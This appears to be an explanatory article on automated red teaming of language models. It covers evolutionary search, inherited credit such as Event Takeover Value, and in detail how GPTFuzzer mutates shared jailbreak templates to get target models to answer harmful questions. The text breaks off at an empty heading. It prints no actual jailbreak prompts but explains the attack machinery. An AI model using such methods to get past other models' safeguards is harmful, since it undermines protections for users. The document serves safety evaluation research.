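# Evolutionary Search with Inherited Credit in Automated Red Teaming

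## Red teaming, evolutionary search and how it goes wrong

Red teaming is the search for inputs that make an AI model behave badly, so that people can measure the failures and fix them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. People can do this by hand, typing prompts and reading the replies. Automated red teaming uses a program to write the prompts, which can try thousands in the time a person needs for a few dozen.

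One family of these programs borrows its method from biological evolution. The program keeps a population of test prompts, scores each by how badly the model responds, breeds new prompts from the high scorers and repeats. Some programs also credit a prompt for its descendants' results, which is known as inherited credit. With or without inherited credit, these programs can find many failures, but the failures may all be of one kind, depending on how the program chooses which prompts to breed from and which to keep.

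### Target, judge, success rate and budget

The target model is the model under test. A judge, which may be a classifier, another language model or a person, reads each response and scores how bad it is. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge scores as failures by the target. The query budget is the maximum number of prompts that the search may send to the target. Suppose the target answers a prompt P with the response L(P), and the judge J returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Red teaming is then the problem of choosing prompts for which J(L(P)) = 1, within the query budget.

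The definition of the success rate leaves several things open, starting with what counts as an attempt. Many studies try each harmful request several times and count it as a success if any try works. If each try works with probability p, the probability that at least one of K independent tries works is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to an older study of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. That study drew 392 responses per request for its own method and one for a rival method, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. A request with a 1% chance of working per try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two figures measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 a set of plain requests, with no attack added, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. For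 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a safety failure. An earlier study, using a different judge, had reported 31% for a single try on the same requests.

Judges also make mistakes. If the target fails with probability α, and the judge flags a share TPR of the real failures and a share FPR of the harmless responses, the expected measured success rate is TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α). For example, two targets might both fail half the time, and a judge might classify 80% of each target's responses correctly. If the judge's TPR and FPR are 0.90 and 0.30 on the first target, the measured success rate is 60%. If they are 0.76 and 0.16 on the second, it is 46%, and the second target looks safer than it is. A search that breeds from high scores makes this worse, since it will favour prompts that produce false positives just as readily as prompts that make the target fail.

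None of this matters much if the aim is to show that a failure is possible, because one bad response is enough. It matters more when someone uses the success rate to measure how thoroughly the search explored the target, because the rate doesn't show whether the successes differ. A rate of 80% over 1,000 attempts could mean hundreds of distinct failures or one failure worded in 800 ways.

Recent experiments suggest that the second case is common enough to worry about. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns reward, and rewarded it only for success. The attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, and the target, Phi-4-mini, were both small and are now dated. Over 24 updates in each of three runs, the share of test requests on which the first attack worked rose from 0–4% to 58–81%.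 The average distance between attacks on the same request, computed from numerical representations of the text, fell by 36–40%, and the share of near-duplicates rose from under 5% to 13–21%. In one run a single family of attacks supplied 79% of the successes, though in another four families split them fairly evenly. Part of the fall in distance is an artefact of length, because the attacks grew longer and this measure tends to place long texts closer together, but the distance still fell by about 30% among attacks of similar length. By the end of all three runs, every test request had at least one success in eight attacks, so a success rate counted that way would have been 100%.

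### One generation of an evolutionary search

Tava's attacker learned by reinforcement and had no population. An evolutionary search reaches a similar result by a different mechanism, which a single generation is enough to show. The example below runs the general loop from Eiben and Schoenauer's *Evolutionary Computing* on an invented population of four prompts.

1. **Evaluate.** The program sends prompts A, B, C and D to the target, and the judge scores the responses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. This score is the prompt's fitness, the number by which the search ranks candidates.
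2. **Select parents.** In tournament selection, the program draws a few candidates at random and takes the best of them, then repeats the draw for each parent it needs. With tournaments of two, D wins every tournament it enters. Say the program picks D twice, C once, and B and D as a pair.
3. **Mutate or recombine.** Mutation changes one parent; recombination mixes two. In current systems a language model usually does the rewriting. D yields two children, C yields one, and the pair yields one child with material from both.
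4. **Replace.** The program evaluates the four children, which score 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and keeps the best four of all eight prompts. The survivors are D, its two mutated children and the child it had with B.

The search has used eight queries and raised its best score from 0.6 to 0.7, but it has lost A, B and C. Every remaining prompt belongs to the clade of D, meaning D and all its descendants. (A lineage is a candidate with its chain of ancestors and descendants.) Under a rule where the children replace all the parents, C's child would have survived, but the search would sometimes lose the best prompt found so far.

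Selection can spread one candidate through a population very quickly. With 100 candidates, tournaments of two and no mutation, suppose the best candidate makes up a share x of the population. Its expected share in the next generation is 1 − (1 − x)², because it wins every tournament in which it is drawn. Leaving aside the chance that it drops out early by bad luck, its share grows from 1% to about 2%, 4%, 8%, 15%, 27%, 47%, 72%, 92% and 99% over nine generations. Eiben and Schoenauer describe selection as the push towards quality, which reduces diversity, and variation as the push towards novelty, which restores it. If selection reduces diversity too early, the population becomes near-copies of one candidate before the search has found better or different ones, which is called premature convergence. The program still runs every evaluation, which Eiben and Schoenauer say takes 99% of the computing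 effort in most real problems, but it no longer benefits from having many different candidates. Some remedies change the scores. Fitness sharing, for example, lowers the scores of candidates that resemble many others.

Language models may produce less variety than expected when used for mutation. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate short programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, so that selection played no part. They ran 150 chains on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. The median chain visited about 10 distinct program structures, compared with about 143 for a conventional operator, which replaces a random piece of the program with another random piece. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a structure already visited in that chain.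 Results varied greatly with the wording of the instruction and with the model. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on reached up to 225 structures, while Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, got stuck on a single structure in some chains. The programs were written in a tiny artificial language, and prompts in English may behave differently. Still, anyone who relies on a language model for mutation in a red-teaming search should probably test first whether it keeps returning to the same structures.

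Staying close to earlier winners also gives an attacker better odds on each attempt, so this tendency is hard to design away. A follow-up experiment in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) found that attacks most similar to a previous success worked 10–15 percentage points more often than attacks most similar to a previous failure. The attacks narrowed sooner when Tava froze the target, which suggests that the narrowing does not come from the target learning to refuse all but a few attacks. After 12 updates, attacks kept about 50% of their original spread against the frozen target, compared with 89% against a target that kept learning. Each condition had only one run, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

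### A five-bit trap

Variety alone is not enough when a search faces a deceptive landscape, a problem in which following higher fitness leads away from the best solutions. The standard small example is the trap function, which Pelikan and Sastry (2004) use as a test problem in *Fitness Inheritance in the Bayesian Optimization Algorithm*. Candidates are five-bit strings. A string of five ones scores 5, and any other string scores 4 minus its number of ones.

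| Number of ones | Strings of this kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose a hill climber flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change only if the score rises. From 01101, which has three ones and scores 1, adding a one lowers the score to 0 and removing a one raises it to 2. The climber therefore removes ones until it reaches 00000, which scores 4, and stays there because every flip lowers the score. It ends at 00000 from all 26 strings with three or fewer ones. From the five strings with four ones, every flip raises the score, but only one in five leads to 11111, the best solution. A climber that starts from a random string finds 11111 with probability 1/32 + (5/32)(1/5), or 1 in 16.

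Statistics about single bits are misleading too. The average score is 2 for strings with a zero in the first position and 1.375 for strings with a one there. A method that works out which bits go with high scores, one position at a time, will therefore favor zeros.

Joining ten such traps into a 50-bit string creates one best solution and, by the formula in *iBOA* (2008), 1,023 other points where a climber gets stuck. The chance that the random climber solves all ten blocks is 1 in 16^10, or roughly one in a trillion. Yet the string of all zeros scores 40 out of a possible 50, which would look respectable to anyone who did not know the maximum. When a single trap spans all s bits, *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2020) gives an expected running time that grows like s^s for the simplest evolutionary algorithm, which keeps one parent and makes one child at a time, while random guessing needs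 about 2^s tries. Following the score is worse than ignoring it on this problem, which is part of the appeal of novelty search, a method that rewards candidates for being unlike earlier ones.

Researchers built the trap to be as misleading as possible, so it shouldn't be assumed that prompts behave like it. A comparable case in red teaming would be a failure that appears only when a prompt combines several features, each of which makes the target more cautious on its own. A search guided by the judge's score would discard all the intermediate prompts that lead to the failure. How often real targets fail this way is an empirical question.

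### Passing scores down and credit up

The five strings with four ones have the lowest score in the table, and each is one flip away from the best solution. A search that ranks candidates only by their own scores will discard these strings first. It would need another way to identify them as good parents.

Smith, Dike and Stegmann proposed fitness inheritance in 1995 as a way to save evaluations. As Pelikan and Sastry recount, a child receives an estimated score from its parents, either their plain average or an average weighted by how closely it resembles each. If the parents scored 0.6 and 0.2, the plain average gives the child 0.4 without any test. If the child resembles the first parent three times as much as the second, the weighted average gives it 0.5. Despite the similar name, this is different from inherited credit. *Efficiency Enhancement of Genetic Algorithms via Building-Block-Wise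 Fitness Estimation* reports that the 1995 method beat ordinary genetic algorithms on a simple bit-counting problem and on aircraft routing. Pelikan and Sastry replaced the averages with a statistical model of which combinations of bits go together. This cut the number of real evaluations by a factor of more than 30 on their test problems, including a factor of 53 on ten joined five-bit traps. They fed the model only scores from real evaluations, because errors in estimated scores could spread from one generation to the next. Saving evaluations is attractive in red teaming because each one requires a call to the target and another to the judge.

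Under inherited credit, an ancestor receives credit (or blame) for what its descendants achieve, and the search uses that credit to decide what to breed from next. Suppose 11110, which scores 0, has a child 11111, which scores 5. Part of the child's score is credited to 11110, making the search more likely to breed from it again. Fitness inheritance instead passes scores from parent to child, so it would have given the untested child an estimate near 0.

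Inherited credit can reach a parent only after one of its descendants has succeeded, so some other rule must keep the parent in the population long enough to produce that descendant. A search that keeps returning to its most productive ancestors may also converge prematurely, leaving a population descended from one ancestor. Inherited credit helps identify good parents, but it does not by itself make the resulting failures different from one another.

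### Success, diversity and coverage

A search can do well on one measure and badly on another, so three quantities need separate names. Success is how often attempts work. Diversity is how much the successful attempts differ from one another. Coverage is the share of a stated set of categories, cells or failure types that the search reached. The three imaginary searches below each have 1,000 attempts and a stated list of ten failure types.

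| Search | Successes | Wording of the successes | Failure types reached | Success rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | Near-copies | 1 | 80% | 10% |
| B | 300 | Very different | 1 | 30% | 10% |
| C | 90 | Mixed | 9 | 9% | 90% |

People tend to overlook Search B. Its prompts look nothing alike, so a text-distance measure would rate them as highly diverse, but they all expose the same weakness.

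Attack methods that succeed often do not always produce diverse attacks. *OpenRT* (2026) compares many published methods. One succeeded on 97.5% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, but had a diversity score of only 0.17. Another had high diversity but an 11% success rate. Two methods based on genetic algorithms had intermediate diversity scores of 0.53 and 0.60, and their mutations often drifted towards similar patterns. Success and diversity can also increase together. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes adding a diversity term to the training of an attacking model. Success fell slightly on the kinds of attack goal used in training but rose on other kinds, and the successful attacks became more varied. With some settings, however, the extra term made training collapse.

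Coverage is harder to measure because it depends on who writes the list of categories. MAP-Elites builds that list into the search as a grid and keeps the best candidate in each cell. Even then, the coverage figure describes only the cells that someone thought to include, and estimating what lies outside them requires separate statistical methods.

Human red teamers have the same problem. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) warn that those given open-ended instructions may drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and that adding more attackers does not guarantee better coverage, since many may exploit the same weakness. Their project gave 225 red teamers specific, randomly generated assignments and collected 8,360 dialogues in January 2024. They then sorted dialogues into 20 clusters by topic, using samples from this project and from two earlier, more open-ended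 efforts, one by Anthropic and one at the DEFCON hacker conference. The three largest clusters held 52% of the Anthropic dialogues and 43% of the DEFCON dialogues, mostly on themes that the organisers had not set as main targets.

By the same count, the three largest clusters held 56% of the STAR dialogues. The specific assignments concentrated the attacks on topics the organisers wanted covered (gender stereotypes, racism and medical topics) rather than spreading them more thinly. Weidinger and colleagues also included conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. The largest cluster among these, requests for advice and recommendations, held 30% of the flagged conversations but only about 1% of the STAR dialogues and about 0.5% of each of the other two sets. Differences in style between users and red teamers may explain some of this gap, and the sets came from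 different systems, but all three projects had largely neglected the topic that users flagged most.

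## Crediting ancestors: the Event Takeover Value experiments of 2006

Inherited credit predates language models. Researchers first used it to choose between search operators, the forms of mutation and recombination available to an evolutionary algorithm. In a red-teaming search, the operators could be different ways of rewriting a prompt. The best mix of operators varies by problem and changes during a run, so many algorithms adjust the probability of using each one as they go. Smith and Fogarty, in *Operator and Parameter Adaptation in Genetic Algorithms*, describe Davis's 1989 work as a well-known early example. Davis adjusted the probabilities of five operators according to their performance over the last few generations.

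The simplest way to measure an operator's performance is to look at the candidates it makes, but this can overlook its contribution to later successes. In the five-bit trap, for example, the operator that turns 11110 into 11111 gets all the credit, and the one that made 11110 looks like a failure.

### Credit along an operator tree

Davis's remedy was to give part of the credit to earlier operators. *What Have You Done for Me Lately?* (Julstrom, 1995) took the same approach. Each candidate carries an operator tree, which records the operators that made it and its ancestors. *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Whitacre, 2007) describes the calculation. If a new candidate scores above the population's median, the operator that made it receives a credit of 1, and an operator L steps further back in the tree receives γ^L, where γ is between 0 and 1.

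Suppose γ is 0.8, mutation produced a successful candidate, crossover (a form of recombination) produced its parent, and mutation produced one grandparent. Along that line of descent, mutation receives 1 + 0.64 = 1.64 in credit, and crossover receives 0.8 instead of the zero it would have received without the tree.

In *Extreme Value Based Adaptive Operator Selection*, Fialho, da Costa and colleagues (2008) agree that making good parents matters as much as making improved offspring. But they cite a 2000 study by Barbosa and Sá suggesting that crediting ancestors sometimes makes results worse, and they leave ancestry out of their own method.

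### Two assumptions about useful candidates

In *Credit Assignment in Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithms*, Whitacre, Pham and Sarker (2006) independently arrived at a similar idea and developed it much further. They begin with what they call the Standard Assumption, that a candidate's score is a fair guide to how useful it will be in finding better candidates. This works well when the landscape has one peak but often fails when it has many. Their alternative, the Search Bias Assumption, is that a candidate that helped to find good solutions has a chance of helping to find even better ones.

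Crediting a parent for its descendants' success can also fail. In the trap, 10000 is one flip away from the dead end at 00000. If 00000 spreads through the population, its parent 10000 earns credit for producing it. This credit corrects for a parent's misleading score only if the descendants' success is not misleading too.

The newest candidates also pose a problem because they have no descendants yet. Whitacre and colleagues considered running the search ahead for several generations to see which of them would prove useful, which would take many extra evaluations. They also considered doing this on a simulation that needs less computation. They instead assumed that an operator's past record predicts its present usefulness. An ancestor may have left the population long before its descendants succeed, but the operator that made it is still available.

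### Event Takeover Value and its four corrections

An event is a single use of an operator to make a single child. In its basic form, the Event Takeover Value (ETV) of an event is the number of candidates in the current population that descend from it. Every survivor counts as 1, whatever its score, so fitness matters only through its influence on who survives. Whitacre and colleagues then made four corrections:

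1. A child with two parents inherits only the ancestry of the parent it resembles more. Otherwise the records would double in size every generation. In preliminary tests, picking a parent at random gave mediocre results, and picking the less similar parent was worse still.
2. Credit halves with every step, so an ancestor x steps back receives 0.5^x from each survivor. The record stops after six steps, where the credit has fallen below 0.02.
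3. An ancestor loses all its credit if it is connected to the current population through only one child. The child may have been the important event, with the ancestor's count rising merely because it came earlier in the same line. Whitacre and colleagues call this genetic hitchhiking.
4. The program recalculates the values every generation and keeps the highest value that each event has reached. A lineage may spread widely and then die out, and a count taken afterwards would miss it.

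An invented family illustrates the corrections. A has one child, B, and B has two children, C and D. C has three children, E, F and G, and D has one child, H. Only E, F, G and H are still alive.

| Ancestor | Living descendants | Steps back | Credit after decay | Credit after the hitchhiking test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
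| D | 1 | 1 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 |

A loses its credit because all four survivors descend from it through B, and D loses its credit because H is its only link to the living population. Suppose that F and G die in the next generation, while E and H survive without having children. B's current value falls to 0.5, and C's falls to 0 because only E now connects it to the population. The program still stores 1 for B and 1.5 for C, and passes these values to the operators that created B and C.

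In the five-bit trap, the hitchhiking rule can remove the credit that would have identified 11110 as a good parent. If 11110 dies after having one child, 11111, whose descendants then spread, all of 11110's credit comes through that child, and the rule sets that credit to 0. A single link in a family tree doesn't show whether the ancestor was a necessary stepping stone or just happened to come first, and the rule treats both as hitchhikers.

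### From credit to operator probabilities

Each operator now has a list of values, one for each event it produced. Averaging these values favours operators that reliably produce small gains over those that usually fail but occasionally start a large lineage. Whitacre, Pham and Sarker (2006), in *Use of Statistical Outlier Detection Method in Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithms*, propose rewarding operators for exceptional results instead. Fialho and colleagues later argued similarly that an operator with rare, large successes will probably average close to zero over its first few trials, and so get few further trials.

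The calculation pools the values from all operators and fits a normal distribution. For each value, it finds p, the probability that a random draw from this distribution would be at least as high. The event's weight is (1 − p)^n, the probability that none of n random draws would be that high, where n is the number of events the operator has produced. The operator's score is the sum of its events' weights. For an operator with five events, an event at the mean (p = 0.5) has a weight of only 0.03, and an event two standard deviations above the mean has a weight of 0.89. The latter weight falls to 0.63 if the operator has produced twenty events, because a high value is less surprising after more attempts.

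Every 20 generations, the program rescales the operators' scores to add up to 1, then moves each operator's probability halfway towards its rescaled score. An operator with a probability of 0.10 and a rescaled score of 0.30 moves to 0.20. No operator's probability falls below 0.02, so one that does badly early on can still prove useful later.

### The factorial experiment

Whitacre and colleagues tested the method on ten standard mathematical functions, with between 2 and 25 variables, using ten operators and a population of 30. They compared eight adaptive designs, covering every combination of three choices:

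- historical credit (ETV) or direct credit, which gives an operator credit only for whether its own offspring survive selection
- outlier detection or a plain average
- diversity control on or off

Diversity control applied random mutation more often when two parents were nearly identical. A ninth design was a simple genetic algorithm with two operators. Each design ran ten times on each function, for 2,000 generations per run.

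A design's performance was the average confidence, from pairwise rank-based statistical tests, that it was better than each of its competitors. "Mean" performance averages this over 20 checkpoints during the run, and "final" performance is the value at the end. The effects below are therefore in points of confidence and do not measure how much better the solutions were.

Historical credit raised mean performance by 15.86 points and final performance by 17.92, the largest effects in the analysis. The full results for final performance were:

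| Factor or combination | Effect | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Historical credit | 17.92 | below 0.001 |
| Outlier detection | −5.52 | 0.009 |
| Diversity control | −0.79 | 0.70 |
| Historical credit × outlier detection | 11.66 | below 0.001 |
| Outlier detection × diversity control | 6.04 | 0.005 |
| Historical credit × diversity control | −6.57 | 0.002 |

The last three rows are interactions, which measure how much the effect of one choice depends on another. Under the usual definitions, adding an interaction to a factor's main effect, or subtracting it, gives that factor's effect under each setting of the other. Historical credit was therefore worth about 30 points with outlier detection (17.92 + 11.66) and about 6 points with plain averages (17.92 − 11.66).

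The 30-point figure comes from an uneven comparison. Under direct credit, each event's value was either 0 or 1, depending on whether the offspring survived, and such values cannot produce outliers. Whitacre and colleagues acknowledge that the two designs combining direct credit with outlier detection therefore never adapted their operators, and they think this is the main reason outlier detection has a negative effect in the table. The comparison using plain averages is fairer to direct credit, because both sides adapted. There, historical credit has an advantage of about 6 points, roughly twice its standard error. Its advantage in mean performance is about 5 points, roughly 1.6 times the standard error. The experiment is good evidence for combining historical credit with outlier detection, but much weaker evidence for historical credit alone.

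Historical credit interacted negatively with diversity control, improving final performance by about 24 points without it and about 11 with it. Diversity control helped the designs with direct credit by about 6 points and hurt those with historical credit by about 7. Whitacre and colleagues offer no explanation. One possibility is that diversity control forces the search to use random mutation however little credit it has earned, which overrides some of the choices that the credit was meant to guide. The experiment tested only one kind of diversity control and judged it by the quality of the best solution, so it doesn't show that inherited credit and diversity are incompatible.

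### A follow-up with more rivals

Whitacre's 2007 thesis tested a revised version against more competitors. The revised version dropped the decay and relied on the hitchhiking test to decide when an ancestor stops earning credit. In the invented family above, B would now receive 4 and C would receive 3, so the older ancestor gets more credit. Keeping these records requires no extra evaluations of candidates, and the average calculation finished within four generations.

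The tests consisted of 20 runs of each design on each of 20 problems, including engineering tasks such as designing a welded beam. The table shows four of the ten designs.

| Design | Share of problems on which it was the best design | Share of problems on which it found the best known solution at least once |
|---|---|---|
| ETV with outlier detection | 27.0% | 90% |
| ETV alone | 15.4% | 35% |
| Direct credit for beating the median score | 4.5% | 55% |
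| Ten operators, fixed equal probabilities | 6.6% | 45% |

"Best known" means the best solution that any design found in these experiments. ETV alone found it on fewer problems than the design that never adapted, so historical credit again depended heavily on outlier detection. But none of the direct-credit designs in this comparison used outlier detection, so the thesis does not show how much of the 90% is due to historical credit and how much to outlier detection.

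The thesis also measured how well a candidate's score predicts its influence on later generations. Candidates with high ETVs usually had high scores, but few high scorers had high ETVs. In populations of 50, even the top-ranked candidates had a median ETV of about 5. On a problem with a single peak, the most influential ancestors clustered near the top of the ranking. On a deliberately deceptive problem, some of them (with ETVs above 40) had ranked fairly low. This is some evidence that deceptive landscapes contain low-scoring candidates worth breeding from, and that a search guided only by scores would undervalue them.

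ETVs roughly followed a power law, with a tiny number of events accounting for most of the descendants. The average event therefore carries almost no information, which helps explain why outlier detection mattered so much. A high ETV can also look like premature convergence, because an event gets the highest possible count when its descendants take over the whole population, whether they differ usefully or are near-copies. The 2006 design forbade exact duplicates, but two candidates could still differ by a tiny amount in one variable.

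### Operators, numbers and a single best answer

All these experiments gave the credit to operators. The algorithms never used a candidate's own ETV to decide whether to breed from it, and Whitacre notes that fitness still drove the rest of the search. If an operator made one excellent ancestor, the program used that operator more often but did not return to the ancestor. The 2006 experiments therefore offer no direct evidence about later systems that credit the candidates themselves, such as GPTFuzzer, which passes rewards up a tree of test prompts, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a parent by the pooled results of its descendants.

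In limited preliminary tests, Whitacre and colleagues found that, of the four corrections, following the more similar parent and keeping the highest value improved most on the basic count. Removing hitchhikers and decaying credit with distance mattered less. The researchers had expected decay to be very important, because chance affects every step between an ancestor and its descendants, and they could not explain why it wasn't. For a similar search, 0.5 per step may not be a good setting, and decay may not be needed at all.

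The test problems also avoided two difficulties of red teaming. Each candidate was a short list of numbers, so the program could compute which parent a child resembled, and evaluating the same candidate twice gave the same score. A prompt rewritten by a language model has no measure of resemblance as obvious as this, and both the target's responses and the judge's scores can vary between attempts. Some lineages would then spread because of lucky scores, and the search would wrongly credit their ancestors.

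The experiments measured only the best solution in each run, not how many distinct good solutions the population held. A run that ended with 30 candidates crowded around one peak would have scored the same as a run with 30 candidates on different peaks of the same height.

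## GPTFuzzer: passing rewards up a tree of test prompts

The 2006 experiments assigned credit to operators, but researchers in software testing later assigned it to individual candidates. In 2023, a red-teaming program called GPTFuzzer applied a version of their method to language models.

### How a fuzzer picks its next input

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of partly random inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer starts with a few example inputs, called seeds. It picks a seed, changes it slightly, runs the program on the result and repeats. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which branches (jumps from one block of code to another) each run takes. If a changed input reaches new code, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds.

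The pool soon holds more seeds than the fuzzer can mutate in the time available, so its results depend heavily on which seeds it selects. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, prioritizes seeds that are small and run quickly. AFLFast prioritizes seeds whose paths through the program have come up rarely, FairFuzz prioritizes seeds that reach rare branches, and EcoFuzz starts with seeds it has not yet mutated. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2021) object in *Evolutionary Mutation-based Fuzzing as Monte Carlo Tree Search* that all four evaluate each seed separately and ignore how the seeds are related.

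Their example is a small program that calls one function if the input begins with "x" and another if it begins with "y". The fuzzer starts with the seeds "x" and "y", then mutates "x" into "xaf" and "xc", and "y" into "ym". Both descendants of "x" reach new branches, so both look promising, and the fuzzer may stay in the first function as long as it keeps finding new branches there. Meanwhile, "ym" is one letter away from another function that no input has reached.

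AlphaFuzz, the fuzzer that Zhao and colleagues built on top of AFL, arranges the seeds in a tree, with each seed placed under the one it came from. To choose a seed, it starts at the root, moves to the child with the highest score, and continues down until it reaches a leaf (a node with no children). Each parent also has a copy of itself among its children, because otherwise the search could never choose a seed again once it had a child. The score is

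q/n + k√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the search has passed through the node, N is the same count for its parent, and k is a constant. The value q is the number of branches that the node's clade reaches and its siblings' clades do not. The first term favours clades that have produced a lot per visit, and the second favours clades that the search has neglected. This kind of score is called UCT, short for upper confidence bounds for trees, and the method as a whole is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), best known from programs that play Go.

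Suppose one clade has 6 branches to itself after 30 visits, and its only sibling has 2 after 5 visits. With k = 1.4, the first scores 0.20 + 0.48 = 0.68 and the second scores 0.40 + 1.18 = 1.58, so the search moves to the second.

After each round, AlphaFuzz adds 1 to the visit count of the chosen seed and all its ancestors, and adds any newly reached branches to their records. An ancestor therefore gets credit for code that its descendants reach. Each branch counts only once, so many near-identical descendants add no more credit than one would.

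Zhao and colleagues ran each fuzzer on each program ten times, for 24 hours each time. On 188 programs with planted bugs, AlphaFuzz found 87 bugs, compared with 83 for AFL, 83 for AFLFast, 76 for FairFuzz and 73 for EcoFuzz. On 18 real programs, it found 53 distinct bugs, while the other four found between 25 and 41. It also reached significantly more code than AFL on 7 of the 18. Because AlphaFuzz replaced AFL's entire rule for choosing seeds, these results do not show how much of the gain came from crediting ancestors. The best value of k was 1.4 on the programs with planted bugs and 0.014 on the real ones, so a value that works well on one kind of target may not suit another.

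### From branches to successes

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied the same loop to language models. Its seeds were 77 templates that people had written and shared online. A template is a passage with a gap for a question, meant to get a model to answer something it would normally refuse. An older ChatGPT model mutated the templates in five ways, such as paraphrasing one or combining two.

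In the main experiments, the program put 100 harmful questions into each new template and sent the resulting prompts to the target. The judge was a small classifier that Yu and colleagues had trained on hand-labelled responses. The template's reward was the share of questions on which it worked. The program added the template to the pool if it worked on at least one question and discarded it otherwise. A budget of 50,000 queries therefore allowed 500 new templates.

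Like AlphaFuzz, GPTFuzzer uses a tree and passes credit to ancestors, but its reward does not favour variety. It has access only to the target's responses, so it has no equivalent of code branches to count. A near-copy of a successful template therefore receives the full reward again, whereas in AlphaFuzz an input that repeats an old path receives nothing.

### MCTS-Explore step by step

GPTFuzzer can choose templates by several rules. One is UCB (upper confidence bound), which ignores the tree and scores every template in the pool by

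r̄ + c√(2 ln N / (n + 1))

where r̄ is the template's average reward, n is the number of times the program has chosen it, N is the total number of rounds and c is a constant. The reward in question is the one earned by the template's children. This is explicit in PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.gptfuzzer_attack.fuzzer.selection*, a re-implementation in a separate software package, where the program chooses a template, tests the child and adds the child's result to the parent's total. So UCB already uses inherited credit, but only over one generation.

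Yu and colleagues worried that UCB would latch onto an early success and keep breeding from the same lineage. Their alternative, MCTS-Explore, passes rewards all the way up the tree. Each round has five steps:

1. **Descend.** Starting from a root placed above all the seeds, the program gives each child the UCT score r̄ + c√(2 ln V / (v + 1)), where V is the parent's number of visits and v is the child's. It moves to the child with the highest score.
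2. **Perhaps stop early.** With probability p it stops there, even if the node has children. Otherwise it keeps descending until it stops early or reaches a leaf.
3. **Mutate and test.** It mutates the chosen template and tests the result on the target.
4. **Adjust the reward.** If the reward is above 0, the new template joins the tree as a child of the chosen one, and the program replaces the reward with max(reward − αL, β). L is the number of nodes on the path, including the root. If the reward is 0, the program discards the new template and the reward stays at 0.
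5. **Update the path.** Every node on the path, from the root to the chosen template, includes the adjusted reward in its average and adds 1 to its visits.

*LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, gives the settings as α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and p = 0.1.

In an invented example, the root has 20 visits and two seeds, A and B. A has 12 visits and an average reward of 0.10. B has 8 visits and no successes, so its average is 0. With c = 0.5, PandaGuard's default, A scores 0.44 and B scores 0.41, so the program moves to A. There is a 10% chance that it stops there and mutates A. Otherwise it compares A's two children. A1 has 8 visits and an average of 0.10, for a score of 0.47. A2 has an average of 0 but scores 0.79, almost entirely because it has only one visit. The program moves to A2, which is a leaf, and mutates it.

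Suppose the new template works on 60 of the 100 questions. The path is root, A, A2, so L = 3 and the adjusted reward is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. A2's average rises from 0 to 0.15, and A's rises from 0.10 to 0.115. If the new template had failed on every question, the program would have discarded it but still counted the zero in its ancestors' averages, lowering A's from 0.10 to 0.092.

The penalty for long paths is meant to stop the search from repeatedly extending one lineage. The table shows the adjusted reward for a short path (the root and one seed) and a longer one (the root and four templates).

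| Questions on which the new template works | Adjusted reward, L = 2 | Adjusted reward, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 30 of 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The floor β removes much of the information in the reward. On the longer path, a template that works on 60 questions passes no more reward to its ancestors than one that works on a single question. From L = 8 onwards, even a perfect template passes up only 0.2, so deep in the tree the reward depends only on whether a template had any success.

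Raising a reward of 0.01 to 0.2 also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes. In tests on ChatGPT's responses, the judge wrongly flagged 2.7% of the harmless ones. If it made independent errors at that rate on another target, a template that never worked would still have a 94% chance of at least one false success in 100 questions. One false success is enough to add the template to the tree and pass 0.2 to each of its ancestors. The real figure is probably lower than 94%, because Yu and colleagues found that most of the judge's errors were on borderline responses, and a flat refusal is easy to recognise. Still, the rule needs a judge with very few false positives.

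Every node on the path gets the same credit, with a penalty that depends on the length of the path. In the first version of ETV, by contrast, credit faded with distance. GPTFuzzer also has no test for hitchhikers, so A gains from everything that A2's descendants achieve. The new template is not on the path, so its result counts only for its ancestors. A template that works on 90 questions therefore starts with the same average as one that works on a single question. The UCT term for neglected nodes gives both an early trial, after which their scores depend on their descendants.

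PandaGuard's version uses a different rule for long paths. It multiplies the reward by 1 − 0.1 × the chosen template's depth, or by 0.2 if that is larger. At depth 3, a reward of 0.6 becomes 0.42, and a reward of 0.01 becomes 0.007 instead of rising to 0.2. Comparing results from "GPTFuzzer" therefore requires knowing which of the two rules produced them.

### The selection experiment on Llama 2

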